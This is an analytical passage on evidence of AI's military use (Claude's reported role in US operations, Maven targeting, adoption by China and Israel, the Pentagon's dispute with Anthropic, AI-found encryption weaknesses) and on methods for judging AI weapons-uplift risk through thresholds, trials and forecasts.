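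Claude's role in any particular operation is less clear. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on video that AI tools were cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he didn't name the tools. The claims about Claude come from the press. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". A *Washington Post* report carried by The News describes Claude as embedded in Maven, which three people familiar with the system said helped to find and prioritise targets.

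Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that these reports give Claude too large a role. Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before language models existed, and Claude seems to have served as an interface that helped the other parts work together, without recommending targets. The two accounts may be compatible, because an assistant that answers an officer's questions about a list of targets affects which ones the officer looks at first, even if other software made the list. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, points out that the details of how planners used Claude are not public.

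News organisations reported that the US military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but public accounts don't establish what Claude did. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed with the Pentagon the use of Claude in specific operations, which neither confirms nor denies the reports.

Records of contracts and product launches show how widely the Pentagon has adopted general-purpose models. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By August 2026, staff could use ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini through one Pentagon website, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). These records are weak evidence about fighting power, because staff may be using the models for anything from planning an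 air campaign to editing a memo.

### China, Israel, Russia and Ukraine

The best public evidence about China comes from patents, research papers and procurement records. Reuters reviewed such documents in 2025 and found about a dozen tenders from military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. These tenders show only what the military bodies wanted to buy. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system based on DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours, but that speed is of little use if the assessments are wrong.

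The evidence of actual use is better for Israel. The Associated Press reported in February 2025, partly from internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An intelligence officer said that the military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which analysts could then check against Israel's own specialised targeting systems. The increase started from a low base and measures usage, so it doesn't show how much the intelligence improved.

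Most public evidence about Russia's and Ukraine's use of AI concerns drones and, for Russia, state-linked hacking. Both armies may well use language models for translation and staff work, as other offices do, but little published evidence shows that these models have changed the fighting.

| Claim | Best public source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American forces used Claude for intelligence and planning | Anthropic's chief executive, with the Pentagon's court case confirming that Claude was in its systems | Strong |
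| AI sped up American staff work in the Iran war | The commander, on the record | Strong for use, weak for the size of the gain |
| Claude helped to identify targets in Iran | Unnamed sources in major newspapers | Moderate, with its exact role disputed |
| Claude contributed to the capture of Maduro | Press reports without details of its role | Moderate for use, weak for contribution |
| China's military wants DeepSeek's models | Procurement records | Strong for interest, weak for use in operations |
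| Israel used commercial AI to process intercepted messages | Company data and an intelligence officer | Fairly strong |
| Language models changed fighting in Ukraine, on either side | Little published evidence | Weak |

### Signs of an effect in battle

Cooper's "seconds" describe individual tasks. A strike also needs a lawyer's advice, a commander's decision and an aircraft in range, and AI may do little to speed those up. If AI makes some of the work k times as fast, and that work used to take up a share s of the total time, then:

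overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

If analysis takes half the time in a process and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole process becomes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if analysis became instantaneous, the process would only be twice as fast. To make the whole process ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up steps that originally took at least 90% of the time.

CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Later figures are a better test than the opening day of a planned war, because staff can prepare the first targets long in advance. Cooper reported a total of more than 5,500 targets on about the twelfth day, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives more than 13,000 after 38 days. The rate therefore fell from about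 1,000 on the first day to roughly 410 a day over the next eleven days, and then to about 290 a day. If the speed of analysis had limited the campaign, the rate should have held steady or risen as staff gained practice. The limit was more likely the supply of worthwhile targets, the number of aircraft and weapons available, or what commanders wanted to hit.

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. This is the most impressive productivity figure, but the exercises largely took place before Claude reached classified networks. The result is evidence for Maven's data-handling and vision software, and also reflects twenty years of progress in sensors and ordinary computing.

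Only one public estimate separates the effect of the language models from that of other tools. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the data behind either number. Multiplied together, they give a fiftyfold gain, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's figure of a tenfold rise in targets struck, unless other steps had become the bottleneck.

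Faster targeting helps only if the targets are right. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Defense One concludes that Maven let the targeting process run faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but a slower staff using the same outdated record might have made the same mistake. No public evidence links the error to Claude.

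A single case can't establish an error rate, and the total number of mistakes matters as well as the rate. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, 13,000 strikes will include about 13 mistakes. If a system lets a force hit ten times as many targets at the same error rate, the force will make ten times as many mistakes.

Other outcomes are even harder to credit to AI. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90% since the war began. Thousands of bombs would explain much of that fall, regardless of how the staff chose the targets.

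An exercise could settle much of this if two similar teams planned from the same intelligence, one with Maven's language features switched on and the other with them off. The Pentagon may have run such a test in secret, but it is making less information public. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts were asking the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish the kind of information it used to.

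### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who benefits from a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how far a force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required extensive reorganisation, so few navies ever mastered them. Suicide bombing was cheap but also required armed groups to reorganise. Newer groups adopted it, while some with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, did not. On this theory, expensive innovations favour wealthy forces, but newcomers may have the advantage when an innovation requires major reorganisation, because they may find it easier to change.

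General-purpose models look cheap by this measure, and China's army can download DeepSeek's for free. If the price were the whole cost, organisation would decide who gained most. Boko Haram fits this prediction because it is a poor insurgency that reorganised, setting up AI units to use the models. Israel also fits, because its intelligence service already had programmers and in-house software that commercial AI could feed into.

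The model is only a small part of Maven's cost. The ceiling on Palantir's contract for the wider project passed $1 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget. A model that can search 179 streams of intelligence is of little use to an army that has only a few. Rich states therefore have an advantage even when their rivals can get the same model for free.

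The organisational work also took years. Google left Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and responsibility for the project moved between offices several times. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran it, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If Maven had done all of the collecting, the same people could have done at most about 33 times as much analysis. That gain would come from joining up databases, which an army has to do before a language model can help much. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

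The reorganisation is also incomplete. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon had neither a framework for its wider plan to connect sensors and commanders across the services nor concrete goals for tracking progress. Palantir says that Maven's users double every six months, and CSIS puts the current number at roughly 80,000. Horowitz's theory gives a reason to expect military benefits to grow more slowly than the number of users, because a service can issue accounts much faster than it can change how its staff make decisions.

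These cases support the theory but are a weak test of it, because after a war it is easy to say that an army that used AI well must have been good at reorganising. A proper test would require measuring each army's willingness to change before a war and then comparing how much each gained from AI. China would be the most informative case, since it has money, data and capable models, but outsiders know little about how its commanders use those models.

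### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). A divided appeals court upheld the exclusion in September.

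The Pentagon's actions are better evidence of how it values these models than either side's speeches. Olson recounts that Central Command used Claude in the strikes on Iran within hours of President Trump ordering agencies to stop using it. Officials evidently thought that removing it at the start of a war would do more harm than keeping it. The 180 days ran out in early September, but Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 11 September the department was still preparing to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic by October.

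Part of that delay reflects how hard Claude is to replace rather than its military value. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "we were single-threaded on one vendor", and that fitting another model into classified systems took a lot of work. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon had also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions, which suggests it saw the model as essential. Yet the department then chose to lose Claude rather than accept limits on its use. The simplest explanation is that it considers frontier models important but expects several companies to be able to supply them.

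The change of supplier also made it possible to measure what Claude had contributed. If planning slowed when the Pentagon removed Claude and recovered once a replacement was working, the difference would show the value of having any language model. If planning did not slow, that would support Defense One's view of Claude as an add-on. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of planning before, during and after the change.

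### Weaknesses in encryption

The cryptography findings announced in December 2026 are a different kind of gain because they involve a discovery. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't remove them unless it replaces the cryptographic method. The companies told the American government and are withholding their methods.

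Officials agree that the findings are serious but not an emergency. Three American agencies said on 2 December that the discoveries affected some systems now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its statement supports the finding but is not an independent discovery of it.

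NIST (2026), the American standards agency, assessed separate research that Anthropic published in the same week on newer encryption methods. It remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The two companies say that the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect those standards either. NIST still wants organisations to move to the new methods much faster than they had planned.

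Whitehouse did not explain why only states should worry, but one likely reason is that breaking a code is useful only to someone who has the coded messages. Intelligence agencies intercept and store communications on a scale that criminals can't match, and can afford computing that would be a poor investment for a thief. In codebreaking, AI might let a state read messages it previously couldn't, whereas the uses reported in Iran mostly involved doing familiar work faster.

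There is no public evidence that any agency has exploited the weaknesses. How much agencies gain also depends on what they already knew. They employ many mathematicians and keep their best results secret, so a flaw that was new to the companies may not have been new to every government. A state that already knew of it would gain nothing, and would lose any advantage it had once everyone else changed their encryption. A capable state would gain most if it didn't know of the flaw and its own AI found it, which is presumably why Anthropic and OpenAI stress that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

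The gain would shrink as organisations replace the vulnerable methods. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030, although Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. The change protects only new messages. An agency that has already recorded messages encrypted with a vulnerable method can keep them until it can read them.

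## Turning the evidence into a judgement of risk

Assessors have no agreed method for judging how much risk the tests, trials and recorded cases add up to. AI companies usually ask whether a model has crossed a threshold they set in advance, or whether it is more dangerous than models already available. Governments and academics more often give a probability. Different methods can lead to opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

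### Capability thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, with policies based on capability thresholds. A threshold set early is harder to change when a release is due and competitors are close behind.

Anthropic has two such lines for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Neither definition contains a number, and a company can argue at length about what "meaningfully" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the policies rely on words such as "severe" and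 "acceptable".

Anthropic has also begun to give a different kind of verdict. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level that called for stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic reached both verdicts because its tests were not good enough to rule out the capability, not because they showed that the model had it.

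In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, still as a precaution. It later judged that Mythos 5.1 does have them. That judgement concerns what the model could do for a user and doesn't mean that anyone has used it that way. A headline saying that a company admits its AI can help to make weapons would be wrong about the two Opus models but roughly right about Mythos 5.1.

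Anthropic judged both Mythos models to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer can therefore judge a model to be below a threshold and still think it could make some attackers considerably more capable.

### The burden of proof

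The main result of Active Site's laboratory trial was compatible both with no effect and with a doubling of the success rate, so the trial found no significant uplift but also could not rule out serious uplift. On this evidence, the developer can release the model if the rule is to allow release unless a model is proved dangerous, but not if the developer must prove it safe.

People who think developers should have to prove a model is safe before releasing it argue that the developer profits from the release while others bear the harm, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Opponents reply that no set of tests can prove a model harmless, so a strict rule would block every release, including those that help defenders and scientists. Reflection AI, an American company that makes open-weight models, argues that publishing a model lets outsiders find its flaws and spreads the benefits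 of AI beyond a few companies.

The two sides could narrow the dispute by agreeing in advance on the largest effect they would accept, then running a trial big enough to rule out anything larger. This would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in Active Site's trial, and AI makes no difference, a trial would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is six times as many as Active Site had.

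Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk when it introduced the third version of its safety policy in February 2026. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might settle the matter, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it concedes that its own uncertainty weakened the case for doing so.

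In practice the company adds safeguards before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes making this practice explicit, with warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 that depend on whether a model eases a particular bottleneck. These levels would reflect how attacks fail better than a single judgement about a whole weapon does. But they would also create more thresholds to argue about, and setting them would require knowing which steps are the bottlenecks, which is disputed.

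### Comparison with models already available

A developer can avoid the question of how dangerous a model is by asking only whether it is more dangerous than its rivals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, takes this approach. It rates Beam "Limited", the rating the company wanted for release, on biological weapons, chemical weapons, computer attacks and loss of human control. "Limited" means that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models, not that Beam can do little.

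Part of the evidence on biology came from a small trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They could use only their assigned model and didn't know which one it was. A specialist scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
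|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant and describes it as slight evidence that Beam is safer.

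It then concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that, because no group worked without AI. The median score of zero is also limited reassurance, because the worry is about the few novices who get far, not the typical one. One person with no scientific training got more than half the marks in an afternoon. One high score in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%, so the trial can't show whether that result was a fluke or would be common.

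In the comparison between the two models, Beam's users may also have done worse because Beam refused to help. In a separate biology test, it refused about 65% of the high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%, and Reflection doesn't mention removing Beam's refusal training for the trial. Anyone who downloads Beam can try to remove that training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training. By that standard, an open-weight model would cross a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. The proper comparison would be between altered versions of both models.

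Reflection's written tests measure ability more directly, and Beam isn't consistently behind on them. On questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first of 13 open-weight models with 61%, though four others were within about a percentage point. All 13 models beat the median score of expert biologists, which was below 31% on the questions in their own fields. Beam therefore doesn't stand out among these models, even though all of them did remarkably well compared with the experts.

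There is still a strong argument for this method. Attackers can pick whichever model suits them, and withholding Beam would not take Kimi K3 away from anyone, so if Beam is worse at everything an attacker needs, releasing it adds almost no risk. But attackers also care about cost. Beam has 501 billion parameters against Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and Reflection advertises that Beam needs a third or a quarter of the computing of many models in its class. A model that many more people can run could add more risk than a slightly more capable one that few can run.

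Critics mainly object that the baseline rises with every release. Beam was compared with Kimi K3 because Kimi K3 was available, although no one had shown that it was safe, and the next model can now be compared with Beam. Defenders of the method answer that a developer is responsible only for what its own release changes. That is fair for a company deciding about one release, but a government deciding whether to spend more on screening DNA orders or patching computers needs a comparison with a fixed point, such as what people could do in 2022. No company is obliged to include that comparison in its release report.

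### A rule written before the results

Gupta and colleagues, whose study of attack plans from July 2026 used web search as its baseline, tried to remove the discretion from words like "material". Their threshold exceedance framework fixes who counts as a non-expert, what kind of attack the plans must cover (in their study, mostly attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties) and how large a gain has to be. The core rule has two conditions:

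p-value < 0.05 ÷ number of comparisons

gain ≥ 10% of the length of the scale

The first condition guards against chance results. With 20 comparisons, each one would have to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of the usual 5%, an adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. The second guards against differences that are real but trivial. The model has to add at least one point on a scale of 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on a scale of probabilities. A measure passes only if it meets both conditions twice, once for plans written with the model from the start and once for plans that people first wrote without it and then revised. One passing measure, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan, is enough for a finding of material uplift.

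The study was large, with 527 usable participants, and at least four specialists assessed each plan. Whether its results crossed a threshold depended heavily on how the threshold was worded. Only the radiological plans met the core rule for material uplift. A separate criterion required at least 10% of the assisted plans to contain instruction as good as an expert teacher's, and the model met it in all four fields, with 19% in biology and 69% in chemistry. A company would therefore have had to act on four kinds of weapon if its policy referred to "expert-level instruction", but on only one if it referred to "material uplift".

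The ten-point condition works badly for rare events. If specialists thought a plan had a 0.5% chance of success without the model and a 5% chance with it, the model would have made success ten times as likely, but the gain would be less than half of what the rule requires. Real estimates can be this low. The lowest of the specialists' average estimates gave the assisted biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. However, nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% plan from a 5% one by reading it, so a rule based on ratios would be triggered by noise. A model that improved plans so much would probably also raise their scores for accuracy or completeness, which could trigger the existing rule without a ten-point gain in the chance of success.

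Setting such a high threshold for declaring uplift reduces false alarms but increases the number of real effects missed. Choosing the statistical formula is therefore a decision about the burden of proof.

After the radiological result, the developer trained the model further and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the criteria when they tested it again. Meeting the criteria this way is a sensible aim for a model that only the company runs, but it doesn't establish that the model has lost the underlying ability.

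### Developers as their own judges

Most of these judgements come from companies that want to sell or publish the model. The companies say nobody else is in a position to make these judgements. They have the versions without safeguards, they can test a model before its release, and they know which results would be dangerous to publish. They also risk embarrassment or worse if a model they cleared contributes to an attack.

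Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when its models were approaching the higher levels. It explained that some of the protections it had promised might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Critics will say that Anthropic dropped its promise when keeping it became burdensome, though more sympathetic readers will credit the company with admitting that the promise was unworkable.

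The new policy also commits Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, with some passages blacked out for reasons that include public safety and trade secrets. In certain circumstances, outside experts without major conflicts of interest must review the full or nearly full text and publish their opinion. When Anthropic announced this, it said that none of its current models required such reviews, but that it was piloting them.

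Outsiders can examine only what a company makes public. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* did this for Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic based its conclusion about CB-2 mostly on sessions in which people probed the model and it failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Such sessions can detect weaknesses that an exam misses, but they are slow, their results depend on who the testers were and how hard they tried, and another group can't easily repeat them. MCNAIR wants third parties to run evaluations and assess the risk themselves.

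Gupta and colleagues fixed the rule beforehand and hid from the graders which plans had AI help. These precautions limit how far a company's hopes can influence its findings, but a company can still choose a convenient rule. Reflection's report drew a general conclusion about both models from twenty participants, which an independent reviewer would probably have stopped.

### Judgements in words and in expert reviews

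The NCSC and other British assessors use fixed phrases for set ranges of probability. A "realistic possibility" is a chance of 40% to just under 50%, "likely or probable" means 55% to 75%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The scale prevents a minister and an analyst from reading the same phrase differently.

The NCSC's outlook to 2027 judged it almost certain that AI would keep making parts of computer intrusions more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. "Almost certain" expresses the agency's confidence that attacks will increase, not the size of the increase, so the judgement would be correct whether attacks rose by 2% or tenfold. The probability scale that the phrase comes from is also coarse for the worst attacks, because its lowest category, a "remote chance", covers everything from one in twenty down to one in a billion.

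Such phrases are hard to combine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* uses them to estimate AI's effect on three parameters that determine the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. The paper says AI-assisted planning is likely to raise two of them. It also says, with less confidence, that there is a "realistic possibility" that AI-enabled coordination will raise all three. If each of the three has a 45% chance of rising, independently of the others, the chance that all rise is about 9%, and the chance that at least one rises is about 83%. A reader who sees the phrase without the table could take it to mean 9%, 45% or 83%.

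Intelligence agencies keep the evidence behind their judgements secret because publishing it could mean losing the source. Sceptics point to 2002, when secret intelligence supported confident claims about Iraqi weapons that did not exist. But outsiders can still check a published judgement after the event. The NCSC published its 2024 forecast about skilled attackers, so readers could later see that it was too low. Regular assessments would make such checks routine. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in November 2025 that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). August Pfluger, the bill's sponsor, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the challenges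 of countering such threats "are not well understood".

The International AI Safety Report works from published research instead. Its experts describe what the studies found, how strong the evidence is and where specialists disagree, but make no policy recommendations. This avoids forcing a false consensus, but leaves readers to judge the risk themselves. The report's best-known idea, which Gupta and colleagues cite, is the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face. They may adopt measures that turn out to be useless if they act on early evidence, but waiting for better evidence may mean the harm happens before they act.

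The more than 100 experts behind a review all read the same few trials, so their views are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. Those trials also measure different things. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9), while Active Site found no clear gain in finishing the laboratory work. A reviewer has to decide how much each result should count. The two are consistent if AI helps more with writing protocols than with carrying them out, so "the evidence is mixed" would be a poor summary. Reviews also go out of date, and the 2026 edition came out in February, too early to include RAND's trial of computer attacks or Juelich's interviews on Boko Haram.

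### Forecasts and risk models

Some forecasters and modellers estimate risk in numbers, as Murray and colleagues did for nine kinds of computer attack and the panel assembled by Parry and colleagues did for large outbreaks. Numbers are easier to use and criticise than phrases, but for rare events they are almost impossible to check. For example, the panel lowered its typical estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in a single year from 0.3% to 0.2%. The probability of a century without such an outbreak would be about 74% if the higher figure held every year and 82% if the lower one did, so even a hundred years without one would barely help to show which estimate was better.

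Forecasters can get round this by predicting things that happen sooner or more often, such as the results of the next trial, though skill at one kind of question may not carry over to the other. They can also predict what an event will look like instead of when it will happen. In October 2026 the Belfer Center published nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, might happen, and two hypothetical scenarios. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

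Writing the predictions down now makes it harder for anyone to claim after an attack that they had expected exactly that. It also gives investigators a list of things to look for. But because the predictions are about how an attack will happen, years without one would count neither for nor against them. The first attack will provide only one case to score, and any of the nine predictions that rest on the same mistaken assumption will fail together. Investigators will also have to agree that AI enabled the attack, which will probably be difficult, judging by the Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases.

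### A worked example

This example combines one factor that researchers have measured with one that they haven't. Suppose trial results are consistent with AI multiplying an attempt's chance of success by anything from 0.7 to 2.6, which is close to Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task. Suppose also that AI multiplies the number of people who try by 1 to 3. No study supports this second range, which represents an assessor's guess that AI won't deter anyone and might triple the number who try.

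The expected number of successful attacks is the product of the two, so AI would multiply it by between 0.7 (0.7 × 1) and 7.8 (2.6 × 3). If the world could expect one such attack every 50 years without AI, it could expect one every 71 years at the low end and one about every six years at the high end.

| What the assessor knows | Change in the total | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two ranges | 0.7 to 7.8 times | 11.1 |
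| The chance of success changes by exactly 1.4 | 1.4 to 4.2 times | 3 |
| The number who try changes by exactly 2 | 1.4 to 5.2 times | 3.7 |

The uncertainty left by Active Site's trial widens the range 3.7-fold, and the unmeasured factor, a guess about motivation, widens it almost as much, threefold. Even a perfect trial that settled the first factor would leave a threefold range. Past a certain point, further funding might do more good if it went to research into who attempts attacks and why they give up, which has had far less of this kind of measurement.

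Multiplying the ends of the ranges exaggerates the spread somewhat, because the two factors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If each range is a 95% interval, and the factors are independent and each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for their product is about 1.0 to 5.5. But independence is doubtful, because a model that made success more likely would presumably also attract more people to try. That would widen the interval towards the range obtained by multiplying the ends.

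A company that reported only the trial would give a range of 0.7 to 2.6 and could truthfully add that this includes no effect. An alarmed critic could just as accurately quote 7.8. The honest approach is to report the full range and state which part of it comes from data.

### Rare and severe harms

The methods disagree most about events that have never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't assign a probability to a catastrophe nobody has thought of, and that people tend to assume the future will hold nothing worse than the past. Companies' policies have this weakness too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they test for a fixed list of dangers.

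Carpenter and colleagues propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, then combining them with quantitative analysis. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. Pricing a risk forces people to state how much damage they expect and how likely they think it is. Insurers would have hardly any past AI losses to work from, so their prices would depend heavily on which scenarios people chose to write.

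In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson (2026) argues that such scenarios are themselves harmful. He says visions of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism, and that officials are repeating the error. He wrote after the House Intelligence Committee marked the approaching anniversary of the September 11 attacks by warning of "Black Swan" AI risks, meaning rare and extreme ones. Although the hijackers used familiar methods, the attacks were also a rare and extreme event that few had planned for, so people who worry about extreme AI risks can cite the same history.

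People usually justify paying attention to rare catastrophes by their expected toll. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand deaths every year. The objection is that the probability is often little more than a guess, and multiplying it by a million deaths makes it look important but no more reliable. If the true chance were one in ten million, the expected toll would be one death every ten years. Both calculations are correct, and we can't tell from trials and recorded cases which probability is closer to the truth.

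AI companies have mostly concentrated on the most extreme risks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. Nearly all the recorded terrorist cases involve conventional weapons, which supports the proposal. A bomb kills dozens or hundreds of people, while an epidemic has no such limit, so companies have good reason to keep a stricter threshold for biology. But that doesn't justify having no threshold for bombs, especially as a company can test more cheaply whether its model helps with conventional weapons, and can learn sooner whether its safeguards work.
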